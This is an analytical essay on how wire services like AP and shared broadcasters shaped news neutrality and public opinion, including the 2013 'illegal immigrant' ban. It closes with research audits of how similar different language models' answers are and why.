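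The study covers one state and one subject, and it relies mainly on one person's sense of what would sway a reader. It also weights stories in tiny and large papers equally, so it doesn't measure what most readers saw. In the same years, audiences and advertising were growing, and newsprint was taking up less of newspapers' budgets. It had taken up nearly half the budget of a big-city newspaper in the mid-1860s, but by 1880 it averaged 17% of costs. Any of these changes could have led publishers both to buy more wire copy and to tone down their own reporters' stories.

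In *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, Schudson (2001) points out that the wire share rose from zero to 47% between 1852 and 1880 without any fall in bias, so it is odd that the next rise, of about the same size, nearly eliminated bias. Schudson suspects that the 1884 election was unusual, because many prominent Republican papers deserted their party's candidate, James G. Blaine, and the candidates' personal honesty mattered more than usual. But one unusual election can't explain why bias stayed below its long-run average in all eight of the elections that followed.

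Schudson also counts a rise in bias between 1888 and 1892 against Shaw's explanation. But the rise fits that explanation rather well, because the wire share in 1892 was 65.5%, the lowest for any election after 1880. On balance, the Wisconsin evidence for replacement is strong and the evidence for imitation is weak.

### From common practice to moral rule

Schudson's larger objection is that a practice does not become a moral rule just by being common. Most people like ice cream, but nobody thinks those who dislike it have failed in a duty. If the telegraph or the market had already made neutral writing the sensible choice, journalists had no obvious need to make it an obligation.

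Schudson dates the obligation to report impartially to the 1920s, about forty years after the break in Shaw's data. American newspaper editors formed a national association in 1922–23 and adopted a code declaring that "News reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". Earlier promises of impartiality had meant less. When Adolph Ochs took over the New York Times in 1896, he promised to report the news without regard to party, then marched with the paper's top editors in a campaign parade.

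In Schudson's account, journalists adopted the rule for two reasons. They wanted an identity separate from the parties and from the new profession of public relations. One critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920. A commitment to facts also let journalists share in the prestige of science, at a time when reformers were attacking party loyalty as corrupt.

The other need was to control staff. An editor with dozens of reporters can't check every judgement they make, but can forbid them to put judgements in their stories. Schudson notes that foreign correspondents, whom editors can hardly supervise, have always had more freedom to interpret events. In the 1930s publishers used the rule against the journalists' union, asking how a reporter who joined it could be objective.

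AP had a part in this history, but it sometimes lagged behind the newspapers that subscribed to it. Its general manager, Kent Cooper, publicly championed factual reporting in 1925. Yet in 1926 AP still prohibited its reporters from writing interviews, a central practice of modern reporting that had been common at newspapers since about 1900.

Europe is evidence against the idea that the telegraph was enough to spread impartial reporting. Havas, Wolff and Reuters were supplying European newspapers by the 1850s, but European journalists accepted objectivity later and less fervently than American journalists did. Schudson cites a survey by Wolfgang Donsbach of journalists who mainly reported or edited, in which a sixth of the Americans also wrote commentary, compared with over 60% of the Germans and about half of the British and Italians. European journalists also thought of themselves as literary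 writers, and Europe had less public relations and a weaker revolt against parties, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

### Markets and telegrams

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the decline of partisan news without giving the wires a special role. In their model, an owner weighs the profit from an informative story against its political cost. Suppose a report of a scandal would attract 10,000 extra readers, each worth one cent in advertising after printing costs. If the report would cost the owner a $150 government printing contract, the owner loses money by publishing it. In a city twice the size, the same report might attract 20,000 extra readers and bring in $200, so the owner publishes. Cheaper newsprint also encourages owners to publish, because it raises the profit on each reader.

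In support, they found that independent papers' share of circulation grew fastest in the cities whose populations grew most. But Schudson doubts that neutrality was the best way to make money. William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal and Joseph Pulitzer's New York World were loudly partisan and led the market. Maras (2013), in *Objectivity in Journalism*, describes an alternative, political explanation from Richard Kaplan, who studied Detroit's newspapers. Kaplan argues that papers broke with the parties when the parties lost authority, after the depression of 1893 and the bitter election of 1896.

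None of these accounts predicts a sudden change in the early 1880s. Independent papers gained the most ground in the 1870s and 1910s. Gentzkow and colleagues also counted partisan words in digitized newspapers, mostly from small towns. The use of "slander" fell gradually, from about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s to a thirtieth as often in the 1920s. Wisconsin's abrupt break may therefore have been partly local, or limited to campaign news.

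The media scholar James Carey made the best-known case for the telegraph in the essay *Technology and Ideology*, arguing that it changed the language of news. Telegrams were expensive, at about a cent per character by one estimate that Maras cites, so correspondents sent bare facts and left the writing to others. Copy for the whole country also had to drop regional expressions. Moran (2015), in *We Send Our News By Lightning*, also credits fast communication but dates the change to the Civil War, two decades before the break in Shaw's data.

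Schudson replies that newspaper prose was still long-winded in 1900 and that correspondents in Cuba wrote romantic, colourful reports, though he bases this on general reading, not a count. Maras also reports Dan Schiller's objection that newsrooms already valued accuracy when the wires arrived. Harlan Stensaas, another historian Maras cites, called in 1986 for historians to re-examine whether the wires had produced objective reporting at all.

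Mindich's *Edwin Stanton, the Inverted Pyramid, and Information Control* describes two standard explanations for the inverted pyramid, a story form that puts the most important facts first. Civil War reporters may have put the main facts first in case the telegraph line failed, or the Associated Press may have used the form because it had to be impartial. Mindich instead points to the terse dispatches of Edwin Stanton, Lincoln's secretary of war. Poynter (2003), an article on the website of an American journalism institute, found his explanation persuasive and called the story about failing wartime telegraphs a myth.

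Errico, April and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of the Summary News Lead*, counted how many of 46,841 newspaper stories from 1860 to 1910 gave the core facts (who, what, where, when, and why or how) in the first sentence. In 1865, when the Civil War ended, none of 2,002 stories did. The share was 1.1% in 1895 and 11% in 1910.

These dates are a serious problem for the idea that costly telegrams created the form. By Shaw's figures, the average telegram cost about $1.05 in 1868 and 31 cents in 1900, so the form spread as the pressure to save words eased. But the dates don't rule out that reporters imitated AP. Errico and colleagues excluded stories of fewer than five sentences, and most early AP stories were a sentence or two long. Reporters could have learned from these briefs to open longer stories the same way, though this would have taken decades. Errico and colleagues prefer to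 credit the growth of science and higher education, but many other things also grew over the same period.

Opening a story with its main point is also distinct from reporting impartially, since both partisan and neutral stories can be written either that way or in order of events. Biased campaign stories became rare in Wisconsin more than twenty years before the summary opening became common in the newspapers Errico and colleagues read, so a single telegraphic style probably did not cause both changes.

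### The AP Stylebook

AP also influences how journalists write more directly, through the AP Stylebook, its manual of rules for spelling, punctuation and word choice. Stepman (2022), in *Associated Press Injects Woke Ideology Into Its Stylebook*, dates the manual's role as a standard guide to 1953. Poynter (2019) notes that most newsrooms can't afford to develop their own manual, so AP's guidance reaches far beyond its own staff. Even a small paper that writes all its own stories can follow AP on what to call the people in them.

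A written rule is easier to spread than an example. Reporters may read neutral dispatches for years without drawing any lesson from them, but a copy editor can enforce a Stylebook entry the day it appears. The Stylebook came too late to have created the norm of impartiality, which editors had written into their own code three decades earlier. But it can help maintain that norm and change what counts as neutral wording.

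The AP Stylebook's guidance now goes well beyond usage. In 2019 AP told journalists to call racist incidents racist. According to Poynter (2022), the 2022 edition added 35 entries on disability and a chapter on "inclusive storytelling", with advice that starts with choosing a story idea. The Stylebook can therefore influence which topics journalists cover as well as the words they use.

Others also influence AP. The Stylebook's lead editor told the Center for Journalism Ethics, in *Changing the conversation one word at a time* (2019), that AP often seeks advice from outside groups, including associations of Black and Native American journalists. A campaigner said in Truthout's *Drop the I-Word* that some newspapers had been removing "illegal immigrant" from AP stories before AP dropped the phrase in 2013, and that the largest papers have their own style guides.

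Critics on the right and the left think the rules are politically slanted. Stepman, writing from the right, says AP now asks reporters to inject bias for the sake of diversity. Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* argues from the left that the stylebook distorts reality in favor of the powerful. Either could be right about a particular entry, and a slanted entry would reach many outlets at once.

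Newsrooms don't always keep to the shared conventions. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (Hu, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) examines the verbs that introduce quotations. "Said" is neutral by convention, while "insisted" may hint that the speaker is wrong. Between 2013 and 2020, centrist outlets increased their use of non-neutral verbs by about 0.6 percentage points, or 20%, which was more than partisan outlets did. Those figures imply a rise from about 3% to 3.6%, so the convention weakened but remained strong.

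### What neutral reports left out

A report can be fair in tone and still omit what readers most need to know. Gentzkow and colleagues compared how newspapers covered two scandals that damaged Republican administrations. In 1872, when the press revealed that a congressman had sold cheap railway-related shares to other politicians, Republican papers used "lie" or a synonym about 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of each article. By the 1920s, when the Teapot Dome scandal broke over leases of the navy's oil reserves, such language was too rare for the researchers to score papers on it.

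But Republican papers still protected their party. In April 1922, papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks after the news broke. Three other Republican papers printed only one of the eight main facts. All of these papers would have seemed impartial if measured by tone alone.

Most city readers could find the Teapot Dome story in an independent paper. They would have had more trouble if a wire service had left it out, because papers of both parties might then have missed it. Shaw's method could not detect bias in which stories a wire service sent. If AP had sent three sober reports of Republican rallies for every one of a Democratic rally, the method would have counted each report as unbiased. Such bias is plausible. *The telegraphed dailies*, a Times Higher Education review of Blondheim's history of the wires, notes that the book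 examines a claim that AP favoured the Republicans in the 1870s and 1880s, the same years in which Wisconsin's campaign news became neutral.

Neutral reporting can also pass on the omissions of its sources. Theodore Glasser's essay *Objectivity Precludes Responsibility* argues that the routines of objective reporting lead journalists to official sources and let them report a claim whether or not it is true. Poynter (2024) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold. The initial police report did not mention the chokehold. A news story that attributed that account to the police would have met the usual standard of neutrality and still left out the chokehold, which became public because a bystander had filmed the arrest.

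## Whether shared news copy changed readers' opinions

Newspapers can reprint a wire service's stories, follow its choice of topics and copy its style without changing readers' opinions. To test whether opinions change, researchers need a case where a wire service changed its copy and some readers saw much more of the change than others. This happened in April 2013, when AP abruptly banned the term "illegal immigrant" from its reports.

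Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, traced this change from AP's dispatches to newspapers and then to survey answers. The paper provides the most direct evidence on whether a wire service can influence what people believe.

### The ban and newspapers' wording

The phrase almost vanished from AP's copy, mostly because AP stopped referring directly to people's legal status. According to *The power of word choice* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, AP published about as much on immigration as before, and the tone and political slant of its coverage did not otherwise change. Readers of AP copy therefore got much the same news without the phrase, so Djourelova could study the phrase's effect separately from that of AP's choice of stories.

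She first measured how much each outlet had relied on AP before the ban by counting how many of every 1,000 articles it published were AP articles mentioning immigrants. An article counted as AP's if it credited AP or if more than half of its opening text matched an AP dispatch from the day before. She needed the second test because no more than 60% of articles credited AP even when their opening paragraph was virtually identical to AP's. She measured reliance before the ban because an outlet that disliked the new wording might have stopped printing AP's immigration stories, and she would later have mistaken it for one that had never used them.

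She then compared how the outlets' wording changed, using difference-in-differences, as in the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Outlets that relied little on AP show how far the phrase was declining anyway. Subtracting their change from the change at outlets that relied more on AP leaves the effect of relying on AP.

Among 2,385 outlets, the share of immigration articles using the phrase fell by 7.2 percentage points more at outlets with above-median reliance on AP than at the others. The working-paper version, Djourelova's *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), reported a 28% fall in articles using the phrase, relative to outlets that did not rely on AP.

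At daily newspapers, about 96% of the extra fall in the phrase's use came from AP stories, while their own reporters' stories hardly changed. Wire copy seems to have had a similar effect in Wisconsin in the 1880s, replacing some of a newspaper's text without changing how its journalists wrote. Left-leaning newspapers may have been an exception, since those that relied more on AP also used the phrase less in their own stories, but the estimate is only marginally significant. Right-leaning newspapers printed AP's new wording in AP's stories but showed no such change in their own.

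The phrase also became less common at outlets that didn't use AP. Across all outlets, its average share fell from 24.7% before the ban to 13.5% after. The estimated effect of AP reliance, multiplied by the average level of reliance, accounts for only about 1.4 of those 11 percentage points. The ban may have influenced the other outlets through the AP Stylebook, or they may have responded to the same pressure as AP. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it removes any change that all outlets shared.

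### Survey answers before and after

Djourelova next calculated how exposed each county was to AP's copy, giving more weight to newspapers with more readers there. She matched this with the answers that about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties gave to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. Respondents selected the immigration policies they supported, such as putting more patrols on the Mexican border. She compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for differences between respondents.

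After the ban, support for more border security was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of AP exposure, a difference equivalent to local newspapers having used about five times as much AP copy on immigration. For comparison, 55% of all respondents supported more border security. The American Economic Association puts the effect at about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Only 54% of respondents said they read a newspaper, and if nobody else changed their mind, the effect among readers would be about 1.5 points. In the working paper, frequent readers did account for the effect.

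Support also fell for letting police question people they suspected of being in the country illegally, for fining businesses that hired them and for denying them public services. Djourelova found no clear effect on support for granting legal status to immigrants who had held jobs and paid taxes. The changes were largest among moderates and in places with few immigrants. These people presumably had weaker views or less experience of their own to weigh against what they read in the newspaper.

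She found no effect on nine other questions, including abortion, health care and gay marriage. If AP-reliant counties had been moving left in general, some of those answers would probably have changed too. The ban also had no detectable effect on how people voted.

### Whether the counties were comparable

The comparison is valid only if opinion in more and less exposed counties would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. The counties can start with different opinions, but the gap must not already be growing before the ban.

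Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, but Djourelova could check whether opinion in the counties had followed similar trends before it. The table converts her estimates into percentage points of support for border security per standard deviation of AP exposure, and shows each year's difference relative to 2012, the last survey before the ban.

| Survey year | Difference relative to 2012 | Statistically significant |
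| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | −0.3 | No |
| 2011 | −0.3 | No |
| 2012 | 0 | (comparison year) |
| 2013 | −0.3 | No |
| 2014 | −1.2 | Yes |
| 2016 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 2017 | −1.4 | Yes |

The more exposed counties show no sign of drifting away from border security before 2013. But the early estimates could each be wrong by more than half a point, so the check could miss a modest difference in trends. The effect also did not appear until 2014. A delay makes sense if people need to read many articles before their views change, but it leaves more time for other events to affect the results. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, for example, may have affected AP-reliant counties differently from other counties.

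Other checks make this less likely. The effect on an index of all the immigration questions did not shrink when Djourelova allowed each county to follow its own straight-line trend. It was also about the same when she compared counties within the same television market in the same year, so differences in regional television news can't explain it.

Perhaps the best check used Reuters, which changed its language only in 2014 and less abruptly. If something else about places with a lot of wire copy had caused the shift, heavy use of Reuters should have predicted it too, but it did not.

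The advocacy group Define American and its partner organizations petitioned AP in 2013 to drop the term, so AP may have been responding to a change in opinion already under way. That would bias the result only if opinion was changing faster in counties whose newspapers used more AP copy. AP made one decision for the whole country, so it seems unlikely to have been responding to those counties in particular.

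### Whether the effect is too large

Djourelova's estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure reduced the phrase's share of local immigration articles by about 1.7 percentage points. It is surprising that such a small change in what people read would reduce support by even 0.8 percentage points.

Survey experiments suggest a smaller effect. Djourelova reviewed several that randomly varied the label in a question. Three found that labels such as "undocumented" produced more favourable views than "illegal", and two found no difference. Dropping the label had the largest effect. People who read about "immigrants" were 29% less negative than those who read about "illegal immigrants", perhaps partly because the first group was also thinking of legal immigrants. If a 1.7-point change in exposure had 1.7% of that effect, support for border security would fall by only about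 0.3 points.

The two results may not conflict. The margin of error around 0.8 runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, so the true effect may be near the bottom of that range. Repeated exposure over several years may also affect opinions more than a single survey question does. AP sells to broadcasters too, so people in AP-reliant counties may have come across the new wording on local radio and television as well as in the newspaper.

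Djourelova also found a result that is harder to explain. Overall changes in how often local newspapers used the phrase, whatever their cause, had no relationship with changes in opinion. Random variation in the newspaper counts would weaken such a relationship, and editors may change their wording in response to readers. Still, the evidence for persuasion depends entirely on the part of the change that came from AP. I think the ban probably did move opinion on immigration slightly, but I am much less certain of the size of the effect than of its direction.

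### An average shift and the differences between people

Djourelova measured the change in the average answer, not in the spread of opinion. The border question could not have shown a separate change in spread, because people either selected the policy or did not. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes, so the average determines it. If support falls from 55% to 54.2%, the standard deviation rises from 0.4975 to 0.4982, and by this measure the public becomes very slightly more divided simply because support has moved closer to half.

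The larger effect among moderates could have narrowed some differences of opinion and widened others. If moderates become less supportive of border security while liberals and conservatives keep their views, moderates move closer to liberals and further from conservatives. Whether the overall spread of opinion rises or falls depends on each group's size and starting views.

Similarly, the ban would have brought the more exposed counties closer to the others if they had been the strongest supporters of border security, but increased the differences if they had already been the weakest.

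Either change would have been tiny. Suppose counties' average support has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the ban lowers support by 0.8 points for each standard deviation of AP exposure. If r is the correlation between AP exposure and earlier support, the new variance between counties is 100 − 16r + 0.64. With no correlation, the standard deviation rises from 10 to 10.03. With a correlation of 0.2 it falls to 9.87, and with −0.2 it rises to 10.19. AP exposure was only weakly related to counties' Republican vote share, income and other characteristics, so its correlation with earlier support was probably weak too.

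The wording people read became more alike in absolute terms, but not relative to how often the phrase appeared. Among the survey respondents, the share of local immigration articles that used the phrase had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points before the ban and 7.7 afterwards. The average share also fell, from 29.7% to 14.1%, and differences have to shrink as a share approaches zero. As a proportion of the average, the standard deviation rose from 39% to 55%.

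### Fox News, Sinclair and local news

Television offers more evidence on what happens when many local audiences share a supplier. In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) examined whether the conservative cable channel Fox News influenced 718 local newspapers. They measured slant by checking whether each article's opening used phrases more typical of Republican speeches in Congress, such as "death tax", or of Democratic ones.

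Widmer and colleagues used Fox News's channel number to estimate the channel's effect on local newspapers. Simply comparing places by how much Fox News they watch would be misleading, because places with many conservatives watch more of it and may also have more conservative newspapers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies assigned these numbers for largely arbitrary historical reasons. Lowering Fox News's channel number by 11 added about 23 minutes of viewing per household a month and moved local newspapers about a tenth of a standard deviation to the right.

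From this, they estimate that raising Fox viewing by one standard deviation would move newspapers half a standard deviation to the right. That is about 3.6 percentage points more Republican-leaning articles, or a quarter of the difference between Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC. The channel numbers changed viewing by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the estimate for a full standard deviation is an extrapolation.

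The newspapers were probably not copying Fox News, because their slant also changed in stories about local schools and hospitals, which Fox News did not cover. The change came several years after the channel arrived and was largest in counties where the channel had won the most votes for Republicans. Widmer and colleagues conclude that Fox News changed readers' politics and that newspapers then adapted to their readers. A newspaper can therefore resemble its readers because the readers changed first, which is why the sudden change at AP is useful. The study measures the average slant of newspapers and does not show whether newspapers became more like each other, or whether readers did.

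An owner can change local news more directly. In 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of television stations, acquired more stations. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) compared these stations with others in the same markets and found that their coverage moved to the right and focused more on national politics. Coverage of local politics fell by roughly 10%, and the stations lost a very small share of their viewers (Martin and McCrain, *Yes, Sinclair Broadcast Group does cut local news, increase national news*). If the stations had been responding to what viewers wanted, one would expect them to gain viewers. These results are also averages, and they don't measure whether the coverage changed viewers' opinions.

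A national supplier can also make local outlets more distinctive. George and Waldfogel (2006), cited by Widmer and colleagues, found that local newspapers gave more attention to local news when the New York Times entered their market.

The arrival of television had the opposite effect. *Media Competition and News Diets*, by Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, examines how it threatened newspapers that bundled their own local stories with national wire news. According to Widmer and colleagues' summary, newspapers lost readers and advertising and cut their coverage, especially of local news. Congressional elections then came to follow presidential elections more closely. This result measures the correlation between two voting choices, not their average or spread.

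### Television and political extremes

Campante and Hojman (2013), in *Media and polarization*, measured a kind of ideological spread, though among politicians rather than the public. They compared American counties that got broadcast television early, in the 1940s and 1950s, with counties that got it later. Members of Congress from the early counties became less ideologically extreme. Broadcast television had only a few channels with very similar content, so the result fits the idea that a narrow supply of news brings opinions together.

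Politicians can move to the centre even when no citizen has changed their mind. Suppose a district has 40 committed voters on the left, 40 on the right and 20 moderates who rarely vote. If television gets the moderates interested in politics and they start voting, candidates have a reason to appeal to them, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

Turnout helps distinguish the two explanations. If television mainly brought moderates to the polls, turnout should have risen. If it made citizens' views more alike, candidates should have become more alike too, giving people less reason to vote. Turnout fell, so Campante and Hojman favour the second explanation. In the 2010 working-paper version, they also report that turnout fell where many people already had radio but rose where few did, so television may have drawn new voters into politics where there had been little broadcast news.

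Evidence from radio gives some further support. Areas with more radio listening had less extreme politicians, but in the working paper this was true only of stations that belonged to a national network, not of independent local ones. This is what one would expect if the shared programmes mattered more than the technology, though it is only a correlation. In both cases, the evidence that citizens' views converged is indirect, because it relies on a model of how politicians respond to voters.

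Cable television later gave people more choice of news. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that cable news channels moved further apart politically between 2000 and 2012. They estimated how cable news affected average votes and polarization, and found that it increased polarization because viewers prefer channels they already agree with. A few large suppliers can therefore widen the spread of opinion if they differ and people choose between them.

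Opinions can move apart even when suppliers all give more attention to the same topic. Schneider-Strawczynski and Valette (2025), in *Media Coverage of Immigration and the Polarization of Attitudes*, followed the same French people from 2013 to 2017 and recorded which television channel each preferred. When a channel covered immigration more, its moderate viewers became more likely to hold extremely positive or negative views of it. Schneider-Strawczynski and Valette attribute this mainly to the extra attention, which brought out prejudices people already had, and less to biased reporting.

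This is the most direct evidence here on how much individual opinions vary, and it shows the variation increasing. A study that measured only the average opinion could have missed that change. AP's ban changed the wording of immigration stories but not their number, so it could not have revealed whether the number of stories influences opinion.

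## How alike the answers of language models are

Unlike subscribers to a wire service, people who use assistants don't all receive the same text, so researchers use audits to measure how much the answers have in common. They send identical requests to many models many times and compare the results. An audit shows the range of answers available, but it can't show which answers people read or what they believe afterwards.

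### Metaphors about time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, for things such as slogans, stories and ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

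Some answers shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models in the Qwen family gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because one company made both.

The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a larger one of river metaphors and a smaller one of weaver metaphors.

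Schaeffer and colleagues, who had shown that answers with quite different ideas often score above 0.8, repeated this test in 2026. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. The two groups were largely a product of mapping the answers in two dimensions. The map kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between the answers' embeddings, so metaphors whose embeddings were far apart could appear side by side. When the researchers grouped the answers using many more dimensions, three methods all found at least four groups for every topic.

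They also had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They did the same for answers that Jiang and colleagues had saved from 43 of the original models.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. Both columns show one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two main ideas, so the correction makes the answers look more concentrated in one way and more varied in another.

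Time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was the least varied of the 12 topics when measured by the similarity of each model's own answers. But some of the original finding held up. Answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers known to express different ideas. The newer models' own answers also had an average similarity of about 0.8, so these models had not solved the problem.

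The evidence that different models are interchangeable is weaker. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. The 50 answers would all have come from one model if each model had kept entirely to its own ideas, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models still differed noticeably.

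Users can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

### Naming a tree

One-word answers are easier to compare because they either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The answer was "oak" 95% of the time for trees and "hammer" 95% of the time for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same word. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

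Without the one-word limit, 95% of answers still named an oak, so the limit did not cause the uniformity. Small or eccentric models did not cause it either, since answers from the 87 models from major companies were at least as uniform as those from the whole set. Answers varied much more in some other categories. Honesty, the most common virtue named, made up only 23% of answers.

Parikh also compared the models with people, which the metaphor audits did not do. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American students to list as many members of various categories as they could. In the 20 categories that overlapped with the census, an average of 36% of students gave the most common first answer, while the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of the students, so three students picked at random would all name it first about 3% of the time.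 Three models would all name an oak about 86% of the time.

Language models may almost never give an answer that is popular among people. Fourteen percent of the students named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. When Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote across 14 categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

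The comparison is inexact because the students wrote lists and the models gave single answers. The students were also an unusually uniform group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more. When asked for a country, the students gave answers that were much more alike than the models' answers. 66% of the students named the United States, which appeared only twice in 820 model answers.

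When models avoided the obvious answer, they often gave the same second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit. They named 12 different fruits, up from four when asked for any fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian. A person who asks three assistants for an original idea may therefore get the same one from all three.

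It isn't clear whether models are becoming more alike. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were among the other models' answers. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, while several of the fifth-generation Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no clear trend across six major companies.

An assistant's favourite tree doesn't affect anyone's view of public policy, and a choice of tree or metaphor can't be wrong. These audits therefore can't measure the correlation between different assistants' errors, which was the most important number in the levee model with several suppliers. They do show that models from competing companies can make the same choice when thousands of others would be equally good, which is a reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

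### Where the sameness could come from

Developers build an assistant in stages, any of which could make its answers more like those of other assistants. They first train a base model to continue large amounts of text, much of which their competitors may also use. They then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions. Usually they train it further to produce answers that get high ratings from people, or from another model that stands in for them. Some of the examples in these later stages come from other models. Finally, when a user asks something, software picks each word from those to which the model gives a high probability.

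The text that base models learn from seems to account for much of the sameness. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they tested. For four of the five, the model still produced one metaphor clearly more often than any other. This tendency must have come from its earlier training, because the examples had taught it only the form of an answer.

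Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the favourites. For each topic, they added one training example that used the existing favourite, and its share of answers reached between 48% and 92%. But when the added example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison, and it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. They concluded that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a shared habit but not introduce one. In their own tests, however, the model did adopt an implausible metaphor once the training data repeated it five to seven times. They also tested fine-tuning on only one small model.

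Base models can produce the same kind of uniformity without any fine-tuning. To imitate an assistant, Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before an unfinished metaphor. Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while base models from two other families compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Shared training text may therefore explain some of the agreement between models, but models trained on it can still differ in the metaphor they use most.

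These favourites are usually not the most common words. Parikh found that in only 14 of the 96 categories was the models' top answer also the one most common in English text, out of all the answers they gave. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in English text, yet the models gave "potato" in only 4 of their 828 answers for vegetables.

Fine-tuning on example conversations makes models give the shared favourite answers much more often. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the 105 models' favourite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning on examples. It then barely changed, at 58% after training on preferences and 57% after a last stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Some of the first jump only reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh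 instead checked which of several leading answers the model rated most likely, the base model already put the shared favourite first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure.

Training on preferences could still narrow answers in other models. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with the scores of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If people like the river and the thief equally but the reward model always scores the river slightly higher, training on that score would teach the assistant to drop the thief. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human feedback did leave answers less diverse than fine-tuning on examples alone.

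The companies' choices at these later stages matter. Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same base model. In Parikh's census, V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven categories. A company can therefore make a model's answers more varied without training it again from scratch on new text.

The evidence that models copy habits from each other is suggestive but thin. When Parikh asked the largest OLMo model to pick a word, the base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 tries. The fine-tuned version gave it in 14% of answers, though that share fell to 2% by the end of training. The fine-tuning data included made-up records of a tool that returned random words, most often "serendipity", but the word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. Two smaller models Parikh tested never gave the word at any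 stage.

The way software picks words can narrow answers further. Suppose a model asked to name a tree gives oak a probability of 60%, maple 25%, willow 10% and baobab 5%. If the software draws words in these proportions, about one answer in 20 will be baobab. A common setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises oak to 83% and cuts baobab to 0.6%. At zero, the answer is always oak. Another common rule keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90%, which would remove baobab.

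These settings explain part of the uniformity but probably not most of it. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, WizardLM-2 went from one of the least conventional models to the most conventional. But the main census used a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and the answers were still highly concentrated. Jiang and colleagues also tried a method meant to produce more varied text, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Many assistants also work through a problem before they answer. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could turn this reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

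### Which solutions models mention

The answers that models give most often matter more when people ask what to do about a public problem. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which solutions language models suggest for climate change. They wrote 64 versions of a request for the best or most promising solution, gave each version to 29 models 50 times per model, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared the base version with the finished one.

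The finished models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social, political and economic change far less. Peter and colleagues say renewable energy was almost 50 times more likely to appear in the large finished models, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives a probability of about 92%, which is 4.6 times the original 20%, still a large increase but much smaller than a 50-fold one.

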